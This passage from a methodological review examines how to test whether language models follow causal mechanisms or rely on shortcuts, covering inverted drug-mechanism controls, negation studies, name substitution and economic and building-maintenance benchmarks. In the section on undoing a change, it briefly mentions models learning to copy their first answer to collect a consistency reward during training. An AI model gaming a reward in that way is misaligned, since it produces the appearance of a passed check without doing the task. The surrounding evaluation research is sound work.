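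Some of this is legitimate because the questions are about misconceptions, so the truth is often that something does not happen. But a classifier can come to depend on the cue. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the features typical of true ones. A second model and then a person checked which answers were true. A truth classifier built on the small model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all 790 TruthfulQA pairs scored 26.7% on the new pairs, far below chance. When they trained it on 476 pairs chosen to remove the cues, it scored 45.0%. Training on 476 random pairs gave about 24%, so the improvement came from which pairs they removed, not how many.

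A baseline that only prompts an existing model can miss patterns in a benchmark that a model could learn through training. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark about images or video, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every question had been tested. On two benchmarks built from templates, training raised the model's score by 17.9 and 13.1 points. In one of them, when a question about which object is closer included a book as an option, the book was the correct answer in 60 of 64 cases. On MMMU, a benchmark that relies on specialist knowledge, training barely helped, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without the images, apparently often from what it had learned in earlier training.

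This kind of check would suit the drug items because they also come from templates. Both halves of an inverted pair should stay in the same fifth, as Namjoo and colleagues' pairs did. Otherwise the model could train on one half and use what it memorized to answer the other.

A good score on partial input doesn't always reveal a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 models only the answer options from three multiple-choice tests. All the models beat chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a test of school science. Some of their written reasoning relied on crude cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but often a model guessed what the question was and answered that. When models did this on the science test, they had guessed the question correctly for 83% of the items they got right and 9% of the items they got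 wrong.

The checking tool *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) uses this distinction. It flags an item for shortcuts only if models can answer it from the options alone but guess the question wrongly. In the tool's validation, GPT-5's judgements on this matched human ones 82% of the time.

In the drug test, Delete-Link and Invert-Link offer the same four answers every time, so the options can't identify the right one for a particular item. Add-Link asks for a mechanism and has no options to exploit. This is an advantage, because *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) found that large reasoning models used information in the options to beat their own free-text scores. Hiding the mechanism is a weak test for leaks because it turns a closed item into an open one, which a model can answer by recalling the biology. A stricter baseline would also hide the names and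 leave only the direction of the new link, so any success would have to come from an artifact.

### Is counting negative words a shortcut?

Even in a perfectly balanced test, a model could count the words for a decrease and accept the drug if the number is odd. This always gives the right answer on a simple chain.

On one view, a model that only counts the minus signs in a supplied chain is still following the mechanism, because counting them is the required computation and the model's answers change when the composed effect changes. On the other view, even a perfect score is weak evidence that the model understands drugs, because the counting rule requires no understanding of biology. A short program could apply it to a chain of made-up words.

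Both views seem right, but about different claims. A high score in the closed setting can show that a model combines the directions it is given. Showing that it knows the directions requires the open setting, where the model has to recall most of the signs before it can count them.

A more serious worry is that the model might count every negative word in the prompt instead of only the decreases along a path from the drug to the disease. The table compares this shortcut with another, rejecting any chain with a reversed link. The items are variations on the example of the drug that lowers an enzyme, which raises a molecule that worsens a disease.

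| Item | Words for a decrease | Does the drug help? | Crude count | Reject any reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Single inversion: the drug raises the enzyme | 0 | No | No | No |
| Double inversion: the drug raises the enzyme, which lowers the molecule | 1 | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| Irrelevant decrease: the enzyme also lowers an unrelated hormone | 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |
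| Parallel paths: the drug lowers two enzymes, and both raise the molecule | 2 | Yes | **No** | Yes |

All of these strategies give the same answers as real sign-following on the first two rows. A double inversion exposes a model that is biased against reversals, but a model that counts negatives still passes, so a test also needs irrelevant negatives or parallel paths. In the last row, each path has one decrease and helps the patient, but adding up the decreases across paths gives an even number and therefore the wrong answer.

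Wording can also help distinguish a model that follows the mechanism from one that relies on surface cues. "A shortage of the enzyme" reverses a sign without using a verb for a decrease, while "tumour suppressor" sounds negative even when nothing in the chain goes down. Test writers should use such phrases equally often in helpful and harmful chains. If only the helpful chains mentioned an irrelevant decrease, a model could use that mention to identify them without following the mechanism.

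### Undoing the change

Another way to detect a model that reacts to the mere presence of a change is to make the change and then undo it. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, call this *double counterfactual consistency*. The model answers a question, changes something in it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. It is consistent if the first and third answers match. The test needs no answer key because it compares two of the model's own answers.

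Unlike in a double inversion, the model undoes its own change, so it only has to detect that it is back where it started.

Lin and colleagues tested six small open models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most of the models were more accurate than consistent, which the researchers attribute to memorized answers. On a set of short programming problems, consistency was generally higher than accuracy. In some of the individual failures they examined, the model had not undone the change. One model restated the change in its third question and carried on as if it had removed it. This kind of failure is evidence about how well a model follows instructions, but perhaps weaker evidence about whether it could work out the effect of a change someone else had made.

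A model can also pass by copying its first answer into the third, because it writes all three answers together. When Lin and colleagues used consistency as a training reward, they had to stop training early to keep models from learning to copy. They suggest generating the three answers separately where copying is a concern.

Separate answers would not solve the problem for yes-or-no questions about drugs. A model that accepts any complete chain would answer "yes" to the original, reversed and restored versions, which is consistent but ignores the direction. For a drug that works, the correct answers are "yes", "no" and "yes", so only the middle answer would show the error, and checking it requires an answer key. The method is therefore better as an addition to inverted controls than as a substitute.

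It can still be useful as a filter. Lin and colleagues had models retry until their first and third answers agreed, which took about four attempts on average. This improved most models' accuracy on altered GSM8K problems, but results on altered programming problems were mixed.

### Changing the names

A model might also pass by using associations it learned in training about the entities named in the question. If it has learned that an enzyme is bad for patients, it may answer correctly without following the causal links. Renaming the entities while keeping the structure tests for this, because a model that follows the links should give the same answer.

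Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, did this with 14 open models and three benchmarks. In CLadder, whose questions supply the probabilities needed to answer them, they replaced variables such as "smoking" and "cancer" with X₁ and X₂. CRASS asks what would have happened in everyday situations, and e-CARE asks for causes and effects. Neither benchmark lists its variables, so Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. The table gives average accuracy as a percentage.

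| Benchmark | Models | Original names | Placeholders | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 5 small | 61.8 | 54.2 | 7.6 |
| CLadder, questions about interventions | 9 large | 64.2 | 57.5 | 6.7 |
| CRASS | 4 small | 74.8 | 47.8 | 27.0 |
| CRASS | 9 large | 91.6 | 62.0 | 29.6 |
| e-CARE | 4 small | 68.3 | 57.2 | 11.1 |
| e-CARE | 9 large | 81.1 | 63.0 | 18.1 |

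(They left one small model out of the averages for CRASS and e-CARE because it gave the same answer to everything.)

The large drops on CRASS and e-CARE are poor support for Yu and Zhou's conclusion that the models show little evidence of structural causal reasoning once the familiar words are gone. What would have happened had someone drunk X₁ depends on what X₁ is. Replacing the nouns with placeholders removes the knowledge needed to answer, so even a perfect reasoner would do worse.

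CLadder is a fairer test, since the numbers in the question are enough to answer it. The drop there is smaller, but 13 of the 14 models still did worse with placeholders. The drop was largest on topics where people have strong expectations, at 21 points for questions about vaccines and 12 for smoking. When asked whether having a sister increases the chance of low cholesterol, Qwen2.5-14B correctly said no with 98.8% confidence, but with placeholders it said yes with 54.7% confidence. The model seems to have relied on the absurdity of the idea instead of the probabilities.

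Some of the drop may come from damaged questions. In another printed example, "drinking" became X₂ but "drink" did not change, so the model read about people who "drink coffee" and then had to say whether "X₂ coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring. Yu and Zhou argue that bad grammar can't be the main cause, partly because the drop vanished on CLadder questions that already used nonsense words as names. That result is only some reassurance, because two of the five models they tested on those questions gave nearly the same answer every time and the other three scored close to chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

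The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model tested separately, had smaller drops of 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE, though about a fifth of its answers were unusable. The stronger reasoning models of late 2026 may not depend on names to the same degree.

Replacing names with placeholders works well for inverted controls in the closed setting. The prompt contains every link, so "drug D lowers protein A, which raises molecule B" keeps everything the answer depends on, provided each entity has the same placeholder throughout. If H − F falls when the names are removed, the model was getting some of its answers from what it knew about the real drugs and proteins. If H − F stays high, familiar names can't be the reason, and the model may be following the signs of the links or counting them. In the open setting, placeholders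 would make the items impossible to answer, because the model has to recall the mechanism and can't do that without the drug's name.

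## Can a model fail for reasons other than matching structure?

A wrong answer to an inverted control doesn't prove that the model was matching structure. The model may have failed to recall the mechanism, missed the reversed word, or relied on what it learned about the drug in training rather than on the prompt. It's also possible that the model's answer was reasonable and the answer key was wrong.

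Simpler questions about the same item can help tell these causes apart. The table shows what to expect from a model that has only one of these problems.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Describes the usual mechanism? | Says which way the altered link now works? | Correct with the full chain and invented names? | Correct with the full chain and real names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recall of the mechanism | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
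| Unregistered reversal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Prior belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Answer key that overlooks a pathway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if told to use only that chain |
| Structure matching | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The answer key can also be wrong because parallel paths leave the overall sign ambiguous. Any disagreement between the model and the key then remains even when the test uses invented names, because the fault is in the chain itself.

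Poor recall seemed unlikely to explain all of o3's errors, because it should hurt positive samples as well as inverted ones. But the drug-mechanism test offers little direct evidence about recall. Mohan and Karaletsos checked GPT-4o's knowledge of unaltered mechanisms by comparing the order of the steps with the database. They did not check whether each link was correctly given as an increase or a decrease, so a model could do well on that check and still get these directions wrong.

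### Does the reversal register?

A reversal often depends on one word, and a model can give that word too little weight while reading everything else correctly. The best recent evidence comes from negated questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) paired questions such as "What is the capital of India?" with copies that differed only in the negation, such as "What is not the capital of India?" They took the questions from six datasets covering facts, logic puzzles and images, and negated each one in up to four ways, using "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". They built 126,756 pairs and kept 105,048 after GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, screened them for grammar, ambiguity and changes of meaning.

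Yoon and colleagues asked eight models the original and negated questions in each test pair separately. When a model got the original question right, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one. Repeating the answer is always a mistake, since New Delhi can't both be and not be the capital of India. The models' average repetition rates ranged from 37% to 71%. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52.0% of these cases, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in 39.7%, and Gemma 3-27B, an open model from Google, in 37.4%, the lowest rate. When models changed their answer, the new one was nearly always of the right kind, such as another city.

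To find out why, Yoon and colleagues examined the internal workings of four open models, mainly Gemma 3-12B. *Attention heads* are the parts of a model that carry information from one word to another. Given "What is the capital of Spain?", some heads use the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". Negation weakens this retrieval. Other heads strengthen the information that the answer should be a city, and certain neurons then promote a particular city, such as Paris. The promoted cities tend to be the same whatever the original answer was. So the model suppresses one answer and promotes another, rather than starting from Madrid to find an alternative. It answers the negated question correctly only if the promoted answer ends up scoring higher than the suppressed one.

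This process can go wrong in two ways. The favourite may be the original answer, as it would be if someone asked what is not the capital of France. Or the original answer may start so far ahead that the suppression isn't enough, which would explain why models repeated confident answers more often. In one important attention head, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, but only from 38% to 17% when it repeated its original answer. Negation still had an effect in the failures, but it was too weak. Yoon and colleagues took 606 such failures, blocked retrieval by five heads and doubled the changes that negation causes in 256 neurons. The model then repeated its original answer in only 58% of these cases.

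The account of confidence is less well supported than the rest. If models repeat confident answers because they retrieve them more strongly, retrieval through these heads should be stronger when the models fail. It was not significantly stronger in any of the four models, and it was significantly weaker in one.

### Training a stronger response

The remedy that Yoon and colleagues propose, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training*, exaggerates the change that negation already causes. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, called a logit. The method sets a target for each one:

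target = original score + β × (negated score − original score)

Here β is the smallest number, starting from 1, that puts an alternative ahead of the original answer by at least as much as the original answer led its nearest rival before the negation.

Suppose Madrid scores 10 and Paris 6 on the original question, and 8 and 7 on the negated one. The model still answers "Madrid". Negation has moved Paris 3 points closer, but Paris needs to go from 4 points behind to 4 points ahead, a shift of 8. So β is 8/3, and the targets are about 4.7 for Madrid and 8.7 for Paris. The more confident the original answer, the larger the shift the model is trained to make. A separate penalty discourages changes to answers on questions without a negation.

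After training with the new method on one dataset of factual questions, Gemma 3-12B changed its answer in 96.6% of new cases from that dataset, up from 58.1%. On the other five datasets the rate rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and general ability barely fell. Ordinary fine-tuning on alternative answers achieved similar rates, but largely by teaching the model to repeat the same few answers. One published breakdown doesn't fit these totals. It divides the cases by whether the original answer was also the model's top answer under negation, and gives rates of 40.2% and 67.1% for the new method, which can't average out to 85% or more.

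This kind of training could also teach a model to drop its confident answer whenever it sees a reversing word. Only double inversions would expose this habit, and the study's four forms of negation include no double negatives, so the results can't rule it out.

### Are these questions natural enough?

People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?" Almost any answer would be correct, so a reader might well assume that "not" was a typo and reply "Madrid". A model trained to be helpful could do the same.

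The checks on the dataset don't address this problem. GPT-5.6 Luna was told to judge grammar and ignore naturalness, and the three researchers applied the same criteria to a sample of 240 questions. Nobody asked ordinary people to answer the questions, so we don't know how often a person would repeat the original answer. The claim that models handle negation differently from people is based on older psychological research.

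There is weak evidence against the typing-error explanation. One dataset uses unfinished statements, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not", which seem a little less odd than the questions. Yet all eight models changed their answers less often on these statements than on the main set of factual questions (43.6% against 55.3% for GPT-5.6 Luna). The evidence is weak because the two sets ask about different facts. A better test would make the negation natural, for example by asking for a wrong option to put in a geography quiz. Comparing the four forms of negation would also help, because "by no means" is unlikely to be a typing error.

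The study does support the narrower conclusion that a reversing word can have too little effect on an answer the model is confident about. But it can't show how often this happens with inverted controls, where the reversal is usually an ordinary verb in an ordinary statement and the question has a sensible answer. Even GPT-4o rarely misread a reversed link on the surface items when it had the mechanisms.

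### Can prior belief outweigh the prompt?

A model can detect a reversal and still answer from its prior beliefs, as o4-mini seems to have done when it explained away the reversed effect of ceftriaxone. Studies of economics and biology show how much such beliefs can affect answers, though some isolate that effect better than others.

In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) selected 1,056 of the 10,490 published economic findings in the EconCausal collection. On these, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces hiring or sustains it. Twenty models read some background, but not the result, and predicted the direction of the effect. In 878 cases, the published result agreed with one of the two views. On average, the models were right on 70.3%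 of the findings that fitted the pro-intervention view and 59.8% of those that fitted the pro-market view. Seventeen of the 20 were more accurate on the pro-intervention findings, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash did slightly better on the pro-market ones.

Difficulty explains little of the accuracy gap between pro-intervention and pro-market findings. When Lee and colleagues matched findings by topic and estimated difficulty, the gap shrank only from 10.5 to 9.5 points. But the gap need not come from ideology. The pro-intervention view was right in 57.7% of the 878 cases. A model that knew 30% of the answers and guessed the rest, choosing the pro-intervention answer at that same rate, would score 70.4% on the pro-intervention findings and 59.6% on the pro-market ones, almost exactly the real averages.

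Such a model's errors would divide evenly between the two views. The real models' errors leaned slightly towards intervention. The difference between the two kinds of error was 2.3% of all errors for commercial models and 7.3% for open ones. Lee and colleagues are cautious about the cause, and mention that the published literature may favour some results over others. Whatever the source of that expectation, a model that expects most drugs to help will do better on positive samples than on inverted ones when it is unsure.

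*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tests language models on policies whose effects match common expectations and on policies whose effects contradict them. In one well-known case, daycare centres in Israel began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased because parents treated the fine as a price. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered questions about 40 policies under five styles of prompt. On the 26 questions that asked for the direction of an effect, they were right 68.2% of the time when the effect was obvious and 69% of the time when it was counterintuitive, so accuracy was no lower overall for surprising effects.

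The difference appeared when the prompt told the models to think step by step. Compared with a plain question, this prompt raised accuracy by 26.7 points on the obvious cases, to nearly 100%, but by only 13.8 points on the counterintuitive ones, to 83.8%. He concludes that step-by-step reasoning only partly overcomes the models' intuitions.

The wording of the questions allows another explanation. They ask what would have happened if the policy had "NOT" been implemented. A model that misses this word and also has the wrong belief makes two errors that cancel, much as two reversals cancel in a chain. For the daycare fines, the correct answer is that lateness would have decreased:

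| | Believes that fines increase lateness | Believes that fines reduce lateness |
|---|---|---|
| **Registers "NOT"** | Decrease (right) | Increase (wrong) |
| **Misses "NOT"** | Increase (wrong) | Decrease (right) |

Perhaps the models sometimes missed the negation when they answered at once but caught it when they reasoned in steps. On obvious cases, catching it would only fix errors. On counterintuitive cases, it would fix some errors but cause others where missing the negation had hidden a false belief, so accuracy would rise less. Both prior beliefs and missed negations would then affect accuracy. Asking the models what each policy did would separate the two effects.

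The evidence is also thin, because only eight of the questions about direction were counterintuitive, and three people who predicted the results agreed with one another only modestly. The models scored lowest, at 38%, on the claim that laws allowing people to carry concealed handguns increase violent crime. Researchers still debate that finding, as He acknowledges, so some of the models' "errors" may be errors in the answer key. The models got 98.7% of the other 14 questions right, but these were all yes-or-no questions with "no" as the correct answer.

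### Reversing two reports together

*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) changes how plausible a set of findings is without changing its logic. In its puzzles, 12 laboratories report on biological experiments, but an accident has flipped some laboratories' records, so that every increase appears as a decrease and the reverse. The model has to work out which laboratories' records are flipped. Two laboratories ran each experiment, and their reports disagree if exactly one of them has flipped records and agree otherwise.

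Each puzzle has 24 constraints: 22 such comparisons and the status of two laboratories, given in the prompt. One comparison is deliberately inconsistent with the rest. The best solution satisfies 23 constraints, a runner-up satisfies 22, and no other satisfies more than 21.

In one version, the runner-up fits familiar biology better. For example, two laboratories both report that a substance mimicking viral RNA reduced the activity of an immune gene that it should increase. A reader can make the biology look normal by assuming that both records are flipped. In the other version, both laboratories report an increase, so the reader no longer has that reason to assume a flip. The reports agree in both versions because reversing two signs leaves their product unchanged. Zeevi and colleagues removed the runner-up's advantage by reversing selected pairs in this way, which kept every constraint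 the same.

| Share of 48 puzzles with the best solution | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bare logical constraints | 90% | 96% |
| Reports, with biology favouring the runner-up | 65% | 27% |
| Reports, with biology neutral | 77% | 79% |

Claude Opus 5 chose the runner-up in 71% of the puzzles when biology favoured it and in 2% when biology was neutral. The change for GPT-5.6 Sol was small enough to be due to chance, but four other models from the same two companies also improved, by 19 to 69 points. This is the cleanest of the three studies because it keeps the logical problem fixed while changing its plausibility.

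Choosing the runner-up isn't clearly a mistake, though. The runner-up breaks one more constraint, but it matches the expected biology in 15 to 21 more of the 44 reports, and a scientist could reasonably count that as evidence. Zeevi and colleagues don't assume that following the constraints is more scientifically correct. The expected directions came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and nobody checked them independently. This defence is weaker for an inverted control, because the prompt states explicitly that the link works differently in these patients.

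Prior belief also wasn't the only cause of Claude Opus 5's errors. In a further test, the prompt asked the model to put the evidence into a formal structure, and it found the best solution in 44% of the puzzles in which biology favoured the runner-up. Adding one sentence explaining that two laboratories had performed each experiment raised this to 92%. Biology favoured the runner-up as strongly as before, so the model seems to have relied on it mainly when it had not worked out which reports to compare.

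### A short diagnostic sequence

Wu and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem when they tested models on tasks with altered rules. A model that fails at base-9 addition may be bad at adding in base 9, or it may have ignored the instruction and added in base 10. They therefore gave the models a *comprehension check*, a simpler question whose answer depends on which rules apply. For base 9, they could ask which number comes after 8. The answer is 9 in base 10 and 10 in base 9. A model that passes has understood the new rule, although it may still stop following it in a longer calculation.

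The same idea gives four questions to ask, in order, about an inverted control. The ceftriaxone item, in which the antibiotic increases a bacterial protein's activity instead of decreasing it, is an example.

1. Ask for the usual mechanism, including the direction of every link. The model should say that ceftriaxone disables PBP2, a protein that bacteria need to build their cell walls.
2. State the altered link and ask only about that link. Does a dose of ceftriaxone now make PBP2 more active or less active?
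3. Give the whole altered chain with invented names. If drug D makes protein A more active, and A builds a wall that the germ needs, could D kill the germ by acting on A?
4. Ask the inverted item itself with its real names, first with the mechanism in the prompt and then without it.

Each question should go in a separate conversation, since asking about the altered link may draw the model's attention to it and improve later answers. Questions 2 to 4 also need a version without the reversal. Otherwise, a model that always answers "more active" would pass the second question, and one that always answers "no" would pass the third.

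Failing the second question suggests that the model did not register the reversal. If it passes that question but accepts both versions of the third, it is probably matching structure, while errors spread across both versions are more likely to be mistakes in combining the signs. If the model passes the third question but fails the fourth even with the mechanism in the prompt, the real names are causing the failure, most likely because of the model's prior beliefs. These results would show whether o4-mini misread the altered link or read it correctly and then fell back on a more familiar explanation of resistance.

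A failure that appears only when the prompt leaves out the mechanism is harder to interpret. If the model also failed the first question, it probably didn't know the mechanism. If it passed everything else, an expert needs to check the answer key, because the model may have found a real pathway that the database omits. Agreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, isn't enough to settle this, because a shared false belief would also produce agreement. In one study, taking the majority answer over ten runs raised accuracy on counterintuitive questions about direction only from 69% to 71.9%.

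Yoon and colleagues scored only questions that a model had first answered correctly. Similarly, scoring a model only on the items for which it passed the first two questions would remove errors of recall and reading, but it would also change the sample. The remaining items would be about the drugs the model recalls best, and its answers about those drugs are probably the hardest for a prompt to change. A careful evaluator would therefore report H − F both for all items and for the filtered ones.

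## What do reversed directions reveal in other causal tests?

Tests in economics, building maintenance and neuroscience also reverse the direction of an effect while keeping most of the surrounding material the same. Models often fail them by repeating a direction from the preceding text or giving an answer that usually goes with similar wording. In several of the tests, a sensible person might have given the same answer, so those failures are weaker evidence that models follow surface cues.

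### A finding from another setting

A policy can have opposite effects in different places, so an economic finding from one place may not hold in another. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) builds a test around this problem, using a collection of published findings that the study of ideological bias later drew on. Each finding has a treatment, an outcome, a description of the setting and one of four labels: positive, negative, no significant effect, or mixed.

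In the main task, a model receives a finding from one study, including its sign, and predicts what another study found about the same or a comparable relationship. In one pair of studies, a field experiment in Jiangxi province, China, found that a higher subsidy increased the take-up of insurance. The model must predict the effect of a higher subsidy on CommCare, a subsidized insurance exchange. The treatment and outcome are roughly the same in both studies, but the setting differs and the sign may differ too.

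The two signs agree in 291 of the 415 pairs and differ in 124. A model that copies the first sign therefore scores 100% on the pairs that agree, 0% on those that differ, and 70.12% overall. The table gives the average accuracy of 19 models, as a percentage, with and without the first finding.

| | No other finding | An unrelated finding | The related finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs agree (291 pairs) | 83.32 | 79.42 | 87.74 |
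| Signs differ (124 pairs) | 55.81 | 51.83 | 44.27 |

When shown the related finding, the models averaged 74.75% accuracy overall but only 44.27% on pairs where the signs differ, 11.54 points lower than when they saw no other finding. On these pairs, they gave the first study's sign in 44% of their answers, up from 28% without the related finding. Extra text alone can't explain the drop, since an unrelated finding lowered accuracy by only about 4 points in either group.

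The gap between 87.74% and 44.27% overstates the copying, because the pairs whose signs differ are harder anyway. The models scored 27.5 points lower on them even with no other finding to copy. Only 50 of these 124 pairs are reversals between positive and negative. The rest involve "no significant effect" or "mixed", which models rarely predict correctly. On the 50 true reversals, though, the related finding lowered accuracy more, by 17.26 points.

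Relying on the first finding is also reasonable up to a point. It has the right sign in seven cases out of ten, and anyone who gives it any weight will do worse on the exceptions, so errors there don't alone show that the models gave it too much weight. But on average, seeing the finding led each model to get about 13 more pairs right where the signs agree and about 14 fewer where they differ, so the relevant evidence didn't improve their overall results. A good forecaster should have done better with it, or at least known when to ignore it.

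Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to this, with 90.6% overall and 80.6% where the signs differ. Qwen3 8B was at the other extreme, with 72.0% overall and 13.7% where the signs differ, which is close to pure copying. Some of Gemini's success may come from having the published results in its training data. Its accuracy was 82.2% on 101 pairs whose second study appeared after August 2025, although those pairs also differ from the main set in other ways.

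The two "comparable" treatments in a pair may differ in important ways, so the sign may change for reasons unrelated to the setting. Lee and colleagues checked for this by keeping only the 170 most closely matched pairs, and the models still did much worse where the signs differed.

### When the first finding is false

In another task, Lee and colleagues replaced the first study's sign with each of the three wrong labels in turn, making 1,245 questions, and didn't tell the models. Copying the false sign now scores only about 10%, because it matches the second study's result in 124 questions. The commercial models averaged 63.7% and the open ones 50.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was again the best, at 87.7%.

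In this task, unlike in an inverted control, the correct answer stays the same when one sign in the prompt changes. A model that ignored the false sign would therefore give the same prediction for all three versions of a pair. The models changed their prediction in 48.8% of cases. Their predictions matched the displayed false sign 32.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% if the signs were shuffled among each pair's three versions.

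The false sign clearly influenced the models, but that may have been reasonable, since they had no way to know it was false and a published finding is normally good evidence. In a small comparison, three economists each answered ten questions with a false sign and got 23.3% right, while the commercial models averaged 50.3% on the same questions. When the first finding was genuine, the economists scored 70.0% and the commercial models 68.9%. Where the signs differed, the economists scored 47.2% and the commercial models 36.3%. Thirty answers per task are too few to rank people against models, but they do suggest that believing a false premise is poor evidence that someone can't reason about economics.

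More reasoning didn't reliably keep the models from being misled either. When Lee and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 models from low to high and turned on extended thinking in Claude Haiku, accuracy on the corrupted questions fell by 9.7 points on average, and agreement with the false sign rose by the same amount. Perhaps the models used the extra reasoning to explain why the finding would carry over.

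### Learning the size but copying the direction

*Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) shows how a model can learn to copy the direction of a correlation, using small models trained from scratch on artificial worlds in which correlation and causation point in opposite directions. Suppose sicker patients take more of a drug and also die sooner. In the records, higher doses go with shorter lives, even though a higher dose would lengthen any given patient's life. A model that copies the correlation gets the direction of the effect backwards.

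Each model had about 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It read a few numerical records from a world, then predicted what would happen if someone set one variable to a given value. Some records were observations, like the hospital data in the example, and others came from interventions, in which someone had set the variable deliberately. Xun got predictions for five values and fitted a line through them, so the slope gave the size and direction of the predicted effect.

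Xun first gave the models only observations to read, and varied the share of their training examples that came from interventions. As that share rose from zero to 100%, the slope more than doubled in size, from 0.169 to 0.384, but still had the wrong sign. The models had learned from interventions how strongly to respond, but they took the direction from the correlation in the observations.

The kind of record in the prompt mattered much more. The next table shows results for three models trained only on interventional questions, all tested on the same 50 worlds.

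| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Nearly flat | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventions only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The second model could use interventions but often didn't. When Xun deleted the observations from its prompt, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. Doubling the number of interventions while keeping the observations made no difference.

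The true effect was positive in all 50 worlds and in every training world, so a model that always predicted an increase would have scored 50, more than the 41 in the last row. The same imbalance lets a model pass inverted controls by relying on one word. Xun found the problem by testing the models on worlds from CLadder, where some effects are positive and others negative. The interventions-only model predicted the wrong direction in 24 of the 27 worlds with a negative effect.

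Xun then retrained the models on worlds with both positive and negative effects. The interventions-only model followed the direction of the effect in new worlds of the same kind, with an average slope about three quarters of the true one. The model also trained on observations produced a slope near zero. These results are better evidence than the original 41, because a model can no longer succeed by always predicting an increase. On the CLadder worlds, however, even the retrained models were biased towards predicting a positive effect.

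It made sense for these models to learn to copy the correlation, because doing so gave the right direction for most training questions. Copying the sign in EconCausal makes sense too, since it works 70% of the time. But Xun's models had a vocabulary of 41 symbols and no English, so the results show only that learning can separate an effect's size from its direction in this way. In a version with 0.93 billion parameters, the model trained on both kinds of record reversed the direction in 14 of 44 worlds, compared with 3 of 50 for the interventions-only model.

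### Maintenance rules with inverted conditions

Large buildings often have automatic rules that raise an alarm when sensor readings meet certain conditions. A technician must then work out what to inspect. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) turned 118 such rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about the right response. In one example, an air handling unit is running, the outside temperature is below 80°F, the cooling valve is more than 97% open, and the air coming out is over 3 degrees from its target. The unit is working hard on a mild day and still missing its target, so something is probably wrong.

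De Silva and colleagues made an inverted version of the test by swapping every "less than" and "greater than" and adding the option "None of the above". The equipment, sensors, thresholds and original options stayed the same. In the example, the day would now be hot, the valve would not be fully open and the air would be close to its target. There is nothing to fix, so "None of the above" is correct. A model that recognizes the type of rule but ignores the comparisons will choose the action that was correct in the original test.

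The table shows results for three models, in percent. The first column is their accuracy on the ordinary questions. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows how often the models gave the old answer when they named an action.

| Model | Right before inversion | Old answer | None of the above | Another action | Old answer, if any action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 63.4 | 20.7 | 15.8 | 80.0 |
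| Mistral Medium | 61.4 | 50.2 | 15.5 | 34.3 | 59.4 |
| Mistral Small | 60.2 | 48.8 | 16.6 | 34.6 | 58.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 kept the old answer 63% of the time and chose "None of the above" 21% of the time. De Silva and colleagues extended the test to eight models, and none chose that option more than 24% of the time. They conclude that models treat rules "more as templates to recognize than as conditions to evaluate".

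They also suggest that more capable models may be more confidently wrong, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the ordinary test and kept the most old answers. The last column supports a simpler explanation. When Claude Opus 4.6 named an action after the inversion, it chose the old one 80% of the time, almost exactly as often as it had been right before. The two rates also nearly match for both Mistral models. The inversion seems not to have changed which action the models chose when they named one, so the model with the most right answers before the inversion kept the most old answers after it.

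One of two rival explanations for these results is that the models noticed the inversion but were reluctant to choose "None of the above". The wording of the questions could encourage this, because having to pick the option that "MOST accurately" accounts for the conditions seems to call for a best guess. Reluctance would explain why the new option scored so low, but not why the old action stayed so far ahead of the other actions, unless it still looked like the best one available.

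That other explanation is quite plausible. The wrong options in most questions come from the rules least similar to the one being tested, so after the inversion the old action may be the only one related to the equipment's readings. Some actions are also vague enough to fit either direction. "Heating issues with the AHU", for example, could account for air that is too warm or too cold. De Silva and colleagues checked the inverted items by hand, but an action that a rule no longer supports may still be sensible for a technician to check.

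Both explanations could be true of the same model. If it dislikes "None of the above", it has to choose an action, and the old one is the most relevant. Two controls would help to separate them from a failure to read the conditions:

- **Add "None of the above" to the ordinary questions.** If Claude Opus 4.6 chose it 21% of the time there too, the inversion would have had no visible effect at all. If it almost never chose it there, the 21% would be a real response to the inversion.
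- **Ask engineers to answer the inverted questions.** Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% on a sample of the ordinary ones, so the experts who wrote the rules would be better judges. Any item on which they kept the old action should go.

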